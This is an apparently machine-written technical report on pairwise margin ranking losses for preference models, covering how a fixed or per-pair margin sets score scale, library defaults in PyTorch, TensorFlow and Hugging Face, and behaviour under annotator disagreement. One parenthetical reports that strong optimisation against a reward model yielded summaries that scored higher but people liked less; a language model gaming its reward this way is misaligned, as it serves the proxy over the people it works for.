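# Pairwise margin ranking losses for preference models: how the margin is chosen and computed

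## Preference models, contrastive pairs and scores

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for responses people would judge better. Many authors call it a reward model because it is best known for supplying the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. Developers train the preference model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's. A margin ranking loss is a training objective that requires the better response to score higher than the other by at least a set amount, the margin, which may be one constant for all the data or computed separately for each pair. The idea comes from research on search engines and predates large language models.

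### From a transformer to a single number

Most preference models begin as ordinary language models. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a final layer converts those vectors into probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model, developers discard that final layer and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. If h(x, y) is the vector that the transformer computes for prompt x and response y, the score is

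f(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where training sets the weights w along with the transformer's own parameters. In the default design that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, h is the vector at the last token, since in a model that processes text from left to right only that position has the whole text behind it. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, attached the linear layer to a special marker token instead, and their smallest model had only about 220 million parameters. Bigger has not always been easier. The team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and settled on 6 billion.

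A preference model takes the prompt and response as one input sequence, so the same response can score well for one prompt and badly for another. It scores each of two competing responses in a separate pass, and only the loss compares their scores. A trained model can therefore score a response without a competing one.

The simplest use of the score is ranking. A developer samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Only the order of the scores matters there. Reinforcement learning is more demanding, because the language model in training receives the score itself as its reward. In the summarisation experiments of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the full reward was

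R(x, y) = f(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from that start. Now the size of a score gap counts. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. For the policy that maximises this reward on average, a gap of D between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one over the worse by exp(D/β), relative to the starting model. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 2 by about 55. Two preference models that rank every pair identically can therefore train quite different language models. (Pushing hard on any of them is risky: in the same summarisation experiments, strong optimisation eventually produced summaries that scored higher and that people liked less.)

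### A pair label gives an order and no distance

The training data consist of contrastive pairs. A contrastive pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled preferred (y⁺) and the other dispreferred (y⁻). The difference between their scores is the score gap,

D = f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)

and a pair is in the right order when D is positive. The labels can come from paid annotators, from votes on a question-and-answer site, or from construction, where a developer builds one of the answers so that it is worse on some stated principle. Rankings break down into pairs too. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset the model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch.

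A pairwise label records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose an annotator grades three answers to the same question 5, 4 and 1. The pairs (5, 4) and (5, 1) both become "the first is better", although the grades in the first pair are much closer. Grades of 100, 2 and 1.9 would produce the same labels. The lost information is easy to see in an early paper on learned rewards for summarisation, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), which presents a regression that fits the human grades alongside a pairwise loss that uses only which grade is larger. According to Lambert, even when annotators give grades, the most common practice is to reduce them to chosen and rejected.

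There are decent reasons to discard the distance, or never to collect it. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge pairs because they held that this gives better calibrated judgments than scoring answers one at a time. In other settings, no trustworthy absolute judgment exists. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, considered a user who gets ten search results and clicks the ones ranked 1, 3 and 7. The clicks don't establish that those pages are relevant in an absolute sense, because a better page may have been at rank 50, where the user didn't see it. But if the user scanned from the top, they passed over result 2 before clicking result 3, which is some evidence that 3 is better than 2. The click on 7 is likewise some evidence that it is better than 2, 4, 5 and 6. Data from about 1,400 queries per cell supported his caution. The average rank of the clicked links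 was almost the same, between 6.0 and 6.3, for three retrieval methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

Getting from an order to a distance takes an assumption about how often people disagree. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and says that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and then dividing top and bottom by exp(f(x, y⁺)), gives

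P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(f(x, y⁺)) / [exp(f(x, y⁺)) + exp(f(x, y⁻))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)) = sigmoid(D)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed label:

logistic loss = −log sigmoid(D) = log(1 + exp(−D))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a preference model this way as logistic regression on reward differences.

| Score gap D | Probability that y⁺ wins | Logistic loss |
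|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Under this model, the gap D is the log odds that a judge picks y⁺. If three out of four annotators prefer y⁺, the summed loss over their four labels is lowest at D = log 3, or about 1.1. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as D grows and never reaches a minimum, so the gap the network learns depends on the other pairs it has to fit with the same parameters and on when training stops.

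This plain loss is still in common use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, trains its models with exactly this loss on a public preference dataset. The loss rests on strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, only the difference in scores affects the probability, and pairs are independent of one another and unaffected by who annotated them. Transitivity is the easiest to violate. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can order all three pairs correctly. The long statistical literature on the Bradley-Terry model also carries over imperfectly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory estimates a separate ability for each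 player, whereas a preference model has to produce every score from a single network.

One property follows directly from the formula. Add a constant c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to every score for prompt x:

[f(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [f(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻) = D

The gap is unchanged, and so are the probability and the loss. Scores of 2 and 0.5 describe the same preference as scores of 102 and 100.5, and in both cases y⁺ wins with probability 0.82. The term b in the linear layer cancels in the same way, so pairs can never teach the network its value. Nor do the pairs fix any comparison across prompts: a 3 for a recipe and a 1 for a proof do not show that the recipe is the better piece of work. (Scaling is different. Doubling both scores doubles D and moves that 0.82 to 0.95.)

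The level of the scores is arbitrary, so developers tend to set it afterwards. The summarisation team shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with the demonstrations its labelers had written. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the distribution of scores was volatile during training, and adds a loss term that pulls scores towards a mean of zero.

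### Pair accuracy and mean reciprocal rank

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. If a model's score gaps (preferred minus rejected) on four pairs are 2.1, 0.3, 0.01 and −0.2, its pair accuracy is 75% because three gaps are positive. The size of a positive gap doesn't affect the accuracy, so 0.01 counts as much as 2.1.

Accuracy well below 100% is normal because people disagree. The InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Pair accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but agreement between two people is not a ceiling on accuracy, so the models probably still had room to improve. If each labeler sides with the majority on 84% of pairs, independently and regardless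 of the pair, two labelers agree about 73% of the time, yet a model that always matched the majority would score 84%. This calculation is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty. An overall figure can also hide a bias, such as one towards longer summaries. The larger summarisation reward model scored a labeler's small improvement above the original summary in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% of cases in which human judges preferred it. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for humans.

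Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) suits tasks with many candidates, one of which should rank first. The reciprocal rank for a question is one divided by the target answer's position when the candidates are sorted by score, and MRR is the average over all questions. If the target comes 1st, 2nd and 5th on three questions, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.57. MRR is more sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving the target from 2nd to 1st place adds 0.5 to the reciprocal rank for that question, while moving it from 5th to 4th adds 0.05.

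Rosset and colleagues used MRR on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The target was the most upvoted answer, mixed with an average of about 40 answers to related questions as decoys. On their scale of 0 to 100, random ordering of a list that long would score about 10, and sorting by length scored 15.0. Which of two public reward models did better depended on the test. On pairs of answers from WebGPT, a web-browsing assistant, the OpenAssistant model reached a pair accuracy of 76.5% and the StackLLaMA model 56.1%. On the Stack Exchange ranking, StackLLaMA did slightly better, with an MRR of 26.8 to OpenAssistant's 25.0. This is at least partly because OpenAssistant's model had trained on WebGPT pairs and StackLLaMA's on Stack Exchange.

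Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave both measures unchanged, but reinforcement learning on those scores would behave very differently.

### Where the margin comes from

Margins reached preference models from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to order items such as search results. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (2000), in *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, worked on predicting grades such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", which have an order but no defined distance between them. In a companion paper, *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, they proved that counting wrongly ordered pairs amounts to counting errors in a classification of pairs. They then fitted a linear utility function so that the better item of each pair exceeded the worse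 by at least 1, minus a penalised slack term. Joachims imposed the same requirement on documents returned for a search query, with preferences taken from clicks. He called the result a ranking support vector machine and noted its resemblance to the earlier method. The 2020 summarisation work also traced its reward modelling back to learning to rank, but used the logistic loss. Rosset and colleagues kept the margin and trained a transformer on contrastive pairs with the loss max(0, m − D), which is zero once the score gap D reaches the margin m.

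In the support vector machines, the required gap of 1 did little more than set the scale of the scores. Requiring a gap of 2 would double the weights and leave the ordering unchanged, provided the penalty on slack changed to match. An early paper, *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, compared using one fixed margin between all neighbouring grades with using a separate margin for each boundary, and found that both beat the existing algorithms. With preference models, the same choice arises for each pair of answers. One answer may have beaten another by 200 votes to 2, while a second pair may have split 5 to 4. Both pairs get the same label, so whoever sets the margin has to decide how far apart the scores should be in each pair.

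## How the margin hinge loss works and what a fixed margin sets

The simplest decision is to use one margin for every pair. For a pair with score gap D, the margin hinge loss is

max(0, m − D) = max(0, m − f(x, y⁺) + f(x, y⁻))

The loss is zero once the gap reaches m. Below m, it rises by one unit for each unit the gap falls short, so its graph is shaped like a hinge. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the loss, as with the logistic loss.

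The word "margin" has a second meaning in this literature. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses it for the score gap D itself, which training is supposed to increase. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool, also logs the average gap between chosen and rejected responses as "rewards/margins". A rising line in that log means that the gaps are growing, not that m has changed.

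### The push on the two scores

A pair is active while its gap D is below the margin m. The derivative of the loss is then −1 with respect to the preferred score and +1 with respect to the dispreferred score, so gradient descent pushes the preferred score up and the other down with equal and constant force. When D exceeds m, both derivatives are zero and the pair has no effect. At D = m the derivative does not exist, and the software substitutes a value by convention.

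Suppose a batch contains three pairs with gaps of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the margin is 0.25. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the gap D has magnitude 1 − sigmoid(D).

| Score gap D | Hinge loss (m = 0.25) | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The pair with a gap of 0.1 is in the right order but still adds to the hinge loss, because its gap is less than the margin of 0.25. Its loss is a third of the misordered pair's, but the two losses have equally large gradients with respect to the gap. The pair with a gap of 0.4 has zero loss and zero gradient. Under the logistic loss, it would still supply 28% of the batch's total gradient magnitude, although the network already orders it correctly by the widest gap of the three.

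The two losses hardly differ for badly wrong pairs. At D = −5, the hinge push is 1 and the logistic push is 0.99. They differ more when D is positive, where the logistic push shrinks to 0.05 at D = 3 but never quite reaches zero. *APLOT* (2025) shows that with a margin inside the logistic loss, the push still fades gradually as the gap passes the margin, whereas the hinge push stops abruptly.

By the chain rule, an active pair moves the parameters in the direction that most increases f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻). For the weights w of the final linear layer, that direction is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻), the difference between the vectors that the transformer computes for the two responses. If one response is a light edit of the other, these vectors may be almost identical, so w barely changes, even though the loss has the same gradient with respect to the scores as for any other active pair.

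A pair that has dropped out can become active again, because all pairs share one set of parameters and an update for one pair can pull another's gap back below m. The loss descends from support vector machines, in which the pairs that lie on the margin or short of it determine the solution, and deleting all the others would not change it. A comment in the code of torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, describes a hinge loss on preference pairs as the support vector counterpart of logistic regression on the same pairs.

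### One margin for all pairs sets the unit

For any positive m,

max(0, m − D) = m · max(0, 1 − D/m)

With D = 0.1 and m = 0.25, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.25 × (1 − 0.4), also 0.15. By the identity, a margin of 0.25 on the scores f is the same requirement as a margin of 1 on the scores 4f. The factor m in front multiplies every pair's loss equally, so it does not affect which network minimises the total.

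A single fixed margin m sets only the scale of a preference model's scores. Multiplying w and b by 4 multiplies every score by 4 without changing the order of the responses. So if a network minimises the loss at m = 0.25, the same network with scores four times as large minimises it at m = 1. Both networks have the same pair accuracy, mean reciprocal rank and best-of-N winner.

The three pairs above illustrate this. Suppose training could only multiply all the scores by a common factor c. A larger c helps the two correctly ordered pairs and hurts the third. At m = 0.25, the total hinge loss is lowest at c = 0.625, which puts the largest gap exactly on the margin. The best c is proportional to m, so at m = 0.5 it is 1.25. The logistic loss has no margin to set, and its best c on the same pairs is always about 3.15 because the Bradley-Terry model fixes what a gap of 1 means.

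If the network can meet the margin m on every pair, m sets only the minimum scale of the scores. A network whose score gaps all exceed m has zero loss, and doubling its scores keeps the loss at zero.

The margin sets the scale of the score gaps, which matters in reinforcement learning because the effect of a gap depends on its size relative to β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Retraining the preference model with m = 1 instead of 0.25 makes the gaps four times as large, so the developer has to multiply β by 4 to get the same policy. Taking β from one project and the margin from another in effect sets the strength of optimisation arbitrarily.

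### Libraries that fix the margin at 1

Some libraries let the user rescale the scores but not set the margin. TensorFlow's *tfr.keras.losses.PairwiseHingeLoss* and Keras' *PairwiseHingeLoss* both compute max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) for every two items i and j in a list where i has the higher label. The 1 is fixed, but the user can change a temperature, 1.0 by default, that scales the scores. If the code divides the scores by a temperature T, as is usual, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − D/T), and by the identity above, T acts as the margin.

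Hugging Face's DPO trainer also uses a fixed margin, which it sets through a parameter called beta. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. In place of a score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference model. The trainer multiplies the difference between the two responses' log-ratios by beta, and its hinge option penalises the pair until the product reaches 1. The documentation therefore describes beta as the reciprocal of the margin. With beta at 0.1, the preferred response's log-ratio must exceed the other's by 10 before the pair stops contributing to the loss.

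The libraries also average differently, which affects how strongly the loss pushes scores apart. In TensorFlow's own example, the better item scores 0.6 and the worse one 0.8, so the pair's loss is 1 + 0.2, or 1.2, but the function returns 0.6 because it divides by the two items in the list. PyTorch's equivalent with a margin of 1 divides by the number of pairs, here one, and returns 1.2. In an example from the Keras documentation, five items form nine pairs with a known order. Their losses add up to 11.6, and the function divides by 5 to return 2.32. A list of n items with different labels has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing by the number of items gives a question with many answers more weight than one with few. Developers who move a training script from one library to the other should expect to retune the learning rate.

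### What ties a margin to a real scale

A fixed margin sets only the unit of the model's output if the model can freely rescale that output and trains until the loss stops falling. Real training doesn't fully meet either condition.

The margin's interaction with the learning rate is simplest when only the final layer trains, on fixed vectors h, by plain gradient descent. Dividing all the weights by m turns a run with margin m, learning rate η and starting weights w₀ into a run with margin 1, learning rate η/m and starting weights w₀/m. The two runs order the responses identically at every step. Raising only the margin from 0.25 to 1 is therefore equivalent to keeping the margin and cutting both the learning rate and the starting weights to a quarter. When the whole transformer trains, the equivalence is no longer exact, but the effect is in the same direction, because the score gaps must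 grow larger at the same learning rate. Adam, which most transformer developers use in some form, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. That largely removes the effect of the constant factor m in the identity, but the gaps must still grow larger to reach the margin.

A support vector machine's objective includes a term that maximises the margin, meaning the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. In *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, Collobert and Bengio (2004) found that this term slowed training by stochastic gradient descent, and that without it the learning rate or early stopping could still control the margin. They then extended the idea to networks with hidden layers. Their margin is a property of the trained classifier, whereas m is a number in the loss, but a developer who changes the learning rate likewise changes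 how widely the network separates its examples, even if m stays the same.

Weight decay penalises large weights, so it penalises a large unit more than a small one. If the penalty on the final layer is (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is its strength, then by the same substitution, margin m with decay λ gives the same ordering as margin 1 with decay λm. A developer who raises m from 0.25 to 1 without lowering λ gets the same ordering as one who keeps m at 0.25 and quadruples λ.

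The effect of a fixed margin also depends on how far apart the scores lie before training. Suppose the initial gaps are normally distributed around zero and m = 0.25. If their standard deviation is 0.05, practically every pair starts out active, and training has to widen the gaps well beyond any present at the start. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 55% of pairs start out active, most of them because they are in the wrong order, so the margin requires little more than the correct order.

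Developers also stop training early, often after a single pass through the data. Rosset and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.000005 for 16,000 steps, just under one pass, to avoid overfitting. No pair was repeated, so the network could not train on the same pair until its score gap reached its margin. Each pair used in training contributed to one update at most, and only if what the network had learned from other pairs still left its gap below its margin. With this schedule, the margin is less a target for each pair to reach than a filter that determines which pairs contribute to an update.

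When pairs in the same data have different margins, rescaling the scores cannot make up for a change to only one of those margins, even with more training. If half the pairs have a margin of 0.25 and the other half a margin of 1, rescaling can turn these into 1 and 4, or into 0.1 and 0.4, but the ratio stays at 4. Changing only one margin changes that ratio, and so changes what the loss requires.

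### The 0.25 for machine-written pairs

In their training data, Rosset and colleagues set the margin for pairs of human answers from Stack Exchange to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' vote counts. Answers written by a language model had no votes, so the researchers gave every pair built from those answers a margin of 0.25.

The constant amounts to an exchange rate. On the vote scale, 0.25 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.78 to 1, such as 16 votes against 9. A tenfold difference in votes gives a margin of 1, four times as large. So the training data required the network to separate an accurate answer from a version with its facts deliberately corrupted by only as much as it separated a 16-vote answer from a 9-vote one. Raising the constant to 1 would have put the corrupted answer as far below the accurate one as a 1-vote answer below a 10-vote one. Whether either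 rate is right is a judgment about how bad fabricated facts are compared with unpopularity, and a single number has to make it for every kind of machine-written pair. The same 0.25 applied when the worse answer had been written without access to evidence, or from irrelevant evidence. (Where one response appears in several pairs, the required gaps can also add up along the chain.)

The team said they chose the vote formula because it worked best, but they gave no argument for the constant. They did have some evidence on preference strength, since annotators had checked each type of constructed pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A constant margin cannot reflect these differences.

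The ranking tests suggest that the constant margin did little harm to the model's ranking of human answers. The team's 7-billion-parameter model had a mean reciprocal rank of 74.9 on Stack Exchange both with the constant and with margins set for each pair from GPT-4's grades. These tests provide little evidence about the ranking of machine-written answers, which were the ones whose pairs received new margins.

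### A margin of zero, and PyTorch's default

PyTorch's *MarginRankingLoss* takes two scores x₁ and x₂ and a label y, which is 1 if the first should be higher and −1 if the second should, and computes

max(0, −y(x₁ − x₂) + margin)

With the preferred response first and y = 1, this is max(0, m − D). The default margin is 0, so a developer who doesn't set a margin trains with max(0, −D). OneFlow and MindSpore, two other deep-learning frameworks, use the same formula and default.

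At m = 0, the loss is zero for any correctly ordered pair, whether the gap is 0.001 or 10. In the batch of three pairs, only the one at −0.2 remains active. Training can therefore stop once the training pairs are in the correct order, even if a small change in wording would upset that order. Number formats also limit how small a useful margin can be. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. If scores of that size are output in bfloat16, a margin of 0.01 only requires the preferred response to score at least one step higher.

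At m = 0, the network can also reach a worse solution by giving every response the same score. Every gap is then zero, so the loss is zero on the whole dataset even though no pair is ordered correctly. The final layer can produce this result by setting w to zero, and training can approach it gradually. Multiplying w by 0.9 cuts the loss of every misordered pair by 10% without changing the order of the scores, so the training loss can fall steadily while pair accuracy does not change.

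LeCun (2006) discussed this weakness in the perceptron loss in tutorial slides on energy-based models, which give good answers a low energy where a preference model gives them a high score. The loss pushes down the energy of the correct answer and pulls up that of the model's own answer until the two coincide. Since it has no margin, nothing in it prevents an almost flat energy surface. LeCun added that it works pretty well in practice, particularly if the form of the model rules out flat surfaces. A linear final layer does not rule them out, but training usually still works because a misordered pair pushes its two scores in the right directions, and a randomly initialised network almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score.

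A final layer that starts with all its weights at zero is the exception. With a margin of zero, every gap then sits exactly at the bend of the hinge, where the loss is already at its minimum, and whether training moves depends on the derivative the software uses at that point. Any positive margin removes the problem, because equal scores then give every pair a loss of m and a full-strength gradient. The logistic loss avoids it for a similar reason, since at equal scores its loss is 0.69 and its gradient has magnitude 0.5. With a positive margin, an average loss that hovers around m is a sign that the network has not begun to separate the pairs. With a margin of zero, the sign is a loss near zero together with poor pair accuracy, which is easy to miss if one watches only the loss.

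The PyTorch function takes a single number as its margin, so a developer who wants a different margin for each pair has to write the loss out, which takes one line of code. By default, the function also averages the loss over all the pairs in the batch, including the inactive ones, so the effective step shrinks as the model improves, unless the optimiser rescales it. In the example with m = 0.25, the average loss is 0.2, and each active pair contributes a gradient of magnitude 1/3 with respect to each of its scores. If only 4 pairs in a batch of 64 are still active late in training, each contributes 1/64, and the total is a sixteenth of what it was when all 64 were active.

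### Very large margins

At the other extreme, m is larger than any gap the network reaches during training. Every pair then stays active, so the average loss is m minus the average gap, a linear function of the scores. Minimising it maximises the average gap, no matter how the gaps are distributed.

For example, on the same three pairs, network A could have gaps of 1, 1 and 1, while network B has gaps of 3, 3 and −1 and so gets one pair wrong.

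| Margin | Average loss, network A | Average loss, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 8.33 |

The network that orders every pair correctly has the lower loss at m = 1, but the network with the mistake has the lower loss at m = 10, because its wider gaps on two easy pairs reduce the loss by more than the misordered pair adds. With m = 1, those easy pairs would have stopped contributing to the gradient long before their gaps reached 3, and only the misordered pair would still have contributed.

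If the vectors h are fixed and every pair is active, the gradient for the final layer's weights w is the average of h(x, y⁻) − h(x, y⁺) at every step, so w moves in a straight line along the average difference between preferred and dispreferred responses. If preferred responses in the data tend to be longer, length will be a large part of that difference, and the pairs in which people chose the shorter answer get no extra weight when the model misranks them. A moderate margin allows the direction to change, because the pairs that length explains drop out and the remaining pairs determine the gradient.

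Once m is larger than any score gap reached in training, increasing it further doesn't affect the trained network. For example, if no gap reaches 10, raising m from 10 to 100 adds 90 to every pair's loss but doesn't change any gradient, so both runs produce the same network.

This is consistent with the scaling identity, since with enough steps and no weight decay, network A could multiply its scores by 10 and meet the larger margin on every pair. A margin of 10 is "very large" only relative to the gaps that a given network, learning rate and number of steps can produce. It therefore makes sense to check the share of active pairs during training before calling a margin large or small. If nearly all pairs are still active at the end, the hinge has acted as a linear loss. If hardly any were active after the first few hundred steps, most of the data contributed nothing after that point.

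### A generalisation bound that depends on the margin

A margin somewhere between those extremes should help the network on data it has not seen. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) derived a bound that makes this precise in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They studied a language model that judges which of two responses is better, and instead of a preference model they trained a small network to estimate how much confidence each of the judge's verdicts deserves. The network takes a list of the probabilities that the judge gives when prompted with different sets of example judgments, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Each training pair consists of one verdict that agreed with the human label and one that did not, usually on different prompts, and the network should give the first higher confidence.

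Write D for the gap between the two confidences, N for the number of training pairs and δ for the accepted chance that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of new pairs in the wrong order ≤ share of training pairs with D < m + O(√[(Φ + ln(3N/δ)) / (m²(N − 1))])

The quantity Φ measures the capacity of the network. For n layers of width h with weight matrices Wₗ it is

Φ = n² h ln(nh) · ∏‖Wₗ‖₂² · Σ(‖Wₗ‖F² / ‖Wₗ‖₂²)

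where ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector and ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Raising m makes the second term of the bound smaller and the first larger, since more training pairs fall short of a larger margin. (In their introduction, Jin and colleagues wrote that a larger margin increases the complexity penalty, which is the second term, but their formula and their own commentary on it show the opposite.)

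The second term shrinks as the margin m grows because a larger margin lets the network tolerate more noise in its weights. If random noise added to the weights changes every confidence by less than m/4, it changes every gap between two confidences by less than m/2, so a pair that was separated by m stays in the right order. The bound comes from PAC-Bayesian analysis, which includes a penalty for how precisely the weights must be specified relative to a guess made before seeing the data. Weights that tolerate more noise need less precision, and the penalty falls with the square of m.

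In a network without a squashing function at the output, doubling the last layer's weights doubles the scores and multiplies Φ by 4. Doubling m also multiplies m² by 4, so the bound stays the same apart from its logarithmic term. A larger margin therefore improves the bound only if the network achieves it without larger weights. In the confidence estimator, a final sigmoid keeps the output between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.3 is 30% of the largest possible gap, whereas it has no such fixed meaning in a preference model with unbounded scores.

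The bound is a weak guarantee. For a network with three layers of width 64, about the size of the one in the experiments, with ‖W‖₂ equal to 1 for each layer and the team's 5,000 training pairs, the second term is at least 1.3 even at m = 1, the largest possible value. That is before including the constant hidden by the O, and the bound is on a share, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The proof also assumes independent pairs, but the team drew its 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so many pairs must share examples. The bound is better read as an argument about the direction of the margin's effect.

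Jin and colleagues used it in that spirit, to choose the margin during training. They minimised

ranking loss at margin m + κ · √(Σ‖Wₗ‖F²) / m

over both the weights and m, alternating between the two. The second part is a simplified version of the bound's second term, and κ sets its importance. For the ranking loss they took log(1 + exp((m − D)/0.1)), a smooth curve that stays close to ten times the hinge loss except near the bend. If most pairs are well separated, raising m costs little and reduces the penalty, so the margin grows. If the judge's agreement with people is erratic, a larger m leaves many pairs short, and the margin stays small. At any moment all pairs share one margin. It adapts to the dataset and to the stage of training, but not to the individual pair.

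With Mistral-7B as the judge on AlpacaEval, a dataset of instruction-following responses, the share of test pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 38.7% at κ = 0 to 33.9% at κ = 0.0001, then rose to 39.4% at κ = 0.01. This share also fell and then rose on the other three datasets, and on two of them it was again higher at the largest κ than at κ = 0.

The margin's share of the gain is harder to determine, because the penalty contains the size of the weights as well as m and so also acts as a form of weight decay. None of the five baselines used a fixed positive margin. Four read confidence from the judge without training, and the fifth was the same network trained with the ordinary ranking loss. The results support using a margin and a penalty over using neither, but they do not show whether a well-chosen constant margin would have done as well as an adaptive one.

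## What the hinge loss learns when people disagree

A fixed margin stays the same however often annotators disagree. If a dataset contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", no score gap gives both labels zero hinge loss, so training has to trade one label's loss against the other's.

### The best gap for one contested pair

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, with p above one half, and let D = f(x, A) − f(x, B). For the annotators who prefer B, the gap is −D. The average hinge loss over all their labels is

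p · max(0, m − D) + (1 − p) · max(0, m + D)

Between −m and m, this simplifies to m − (2p − 1)D, which falls as D grows. Above m, the first term is zero and the second keeps rising. The loss is therefore lowest at D = m for every p between one half and 1. The average logistic loss has the derivative sigmoid(D) − p, so it is lowest at D = log[p/(1 − p)], which increases with p.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, hinge | Net hinge push below the margin | Best gap, logistic |
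|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | m | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | m | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | m | 0.90 | 2.94 |

The gap that minimizes the hinge loss depends on which response the majority prefers, but not on the size of the majority. If 51 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best gap is m. If two of those 51 change their minds, the best gap becomes −m, while the logistic optimum moves only from 0.04 to −0.04. If the vote is split 50–50, every gap between −m and m has the same hinge loss.

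Reinforcement learning carries the difference into the policy. With m = 1 and β = 0.5, the hinge optimum multiplies the odds of the response most annotators preferred by about 7, whether that majority was 55% or 95%. The logistic optimum multiplies them by about 1.5 at 55% and 361 at 95%. Neither is obviously right, because nearly everyone may prefer a response that is only slightly better, so the share who prefer it doesn't measure how much better it is.

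The third column matters when training stops early. Below the margin, the two groups of labels push in opposite directions and leave a net force of 2p − 1. From the same start, a 95% pair moves towards the margin nine times as fast as a 55% pair, so a briefly trained network may still show some of the difference in agreement. (Most datasets have one label per pair. The share p then describes a group of similar pairs that the network cannot tell apart.)

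With PyTorch's default margin of zero, the loss on any contested pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so if every pair is contested, giving all responses the same score is optimal.

### Margins that differ from label to label

The hinge loss can recover how much people agree if the margin varies between the labels on a single pair. The following derivation is original to this report and takes only one derivative.

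Give each label its own positive margin M and consider a gap D of zero or more. The minority labels are all active, since their gap is −D, and together they push D down with force 1 − p. A majority label pushes D up only if its margin is larger than D. The forces balance when

share of majority margins above D = (1 − p)/p

When p = 0.8, the right side is 0.25, so the best gap is the 75th percentile of the majority's margins. The best gap is about the 18th percentile when p = 0.55 and about the 95th when p = 0.95.

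Suppose four of five annotators prefer A, with margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At a gap of 0.3, two majority labels still push the gap up, while the one minority label pushes it down. Between 0.5 and 1, only one majority label pushes up, so the two forces cancel and any gap in that range is optimal. The fifth annotator's margin doesn't change this range as long as it is positive.

The spread of the margins determines how the best gap depends on agreement. If the margins follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share of them above D is exp(−D), and the best gap is log[p/(1 − p)], as with the logistic loss. If a developer instead computes one margin per pair and applies it to every label on that pair, the best gap is m again, whatever p is, so the gap can reflect agreement only if the formula for m does.

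### Three items that cannot all be one margin apart

So far the gap could take any value. In a preference model, it has to be the difference between two scores, and those scores also appear in other pairs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the log odds minimise the logistic loss among functions that can assign a separate value to each prompt and pair of responses, which gives them more freedom than a model that scores single responses.

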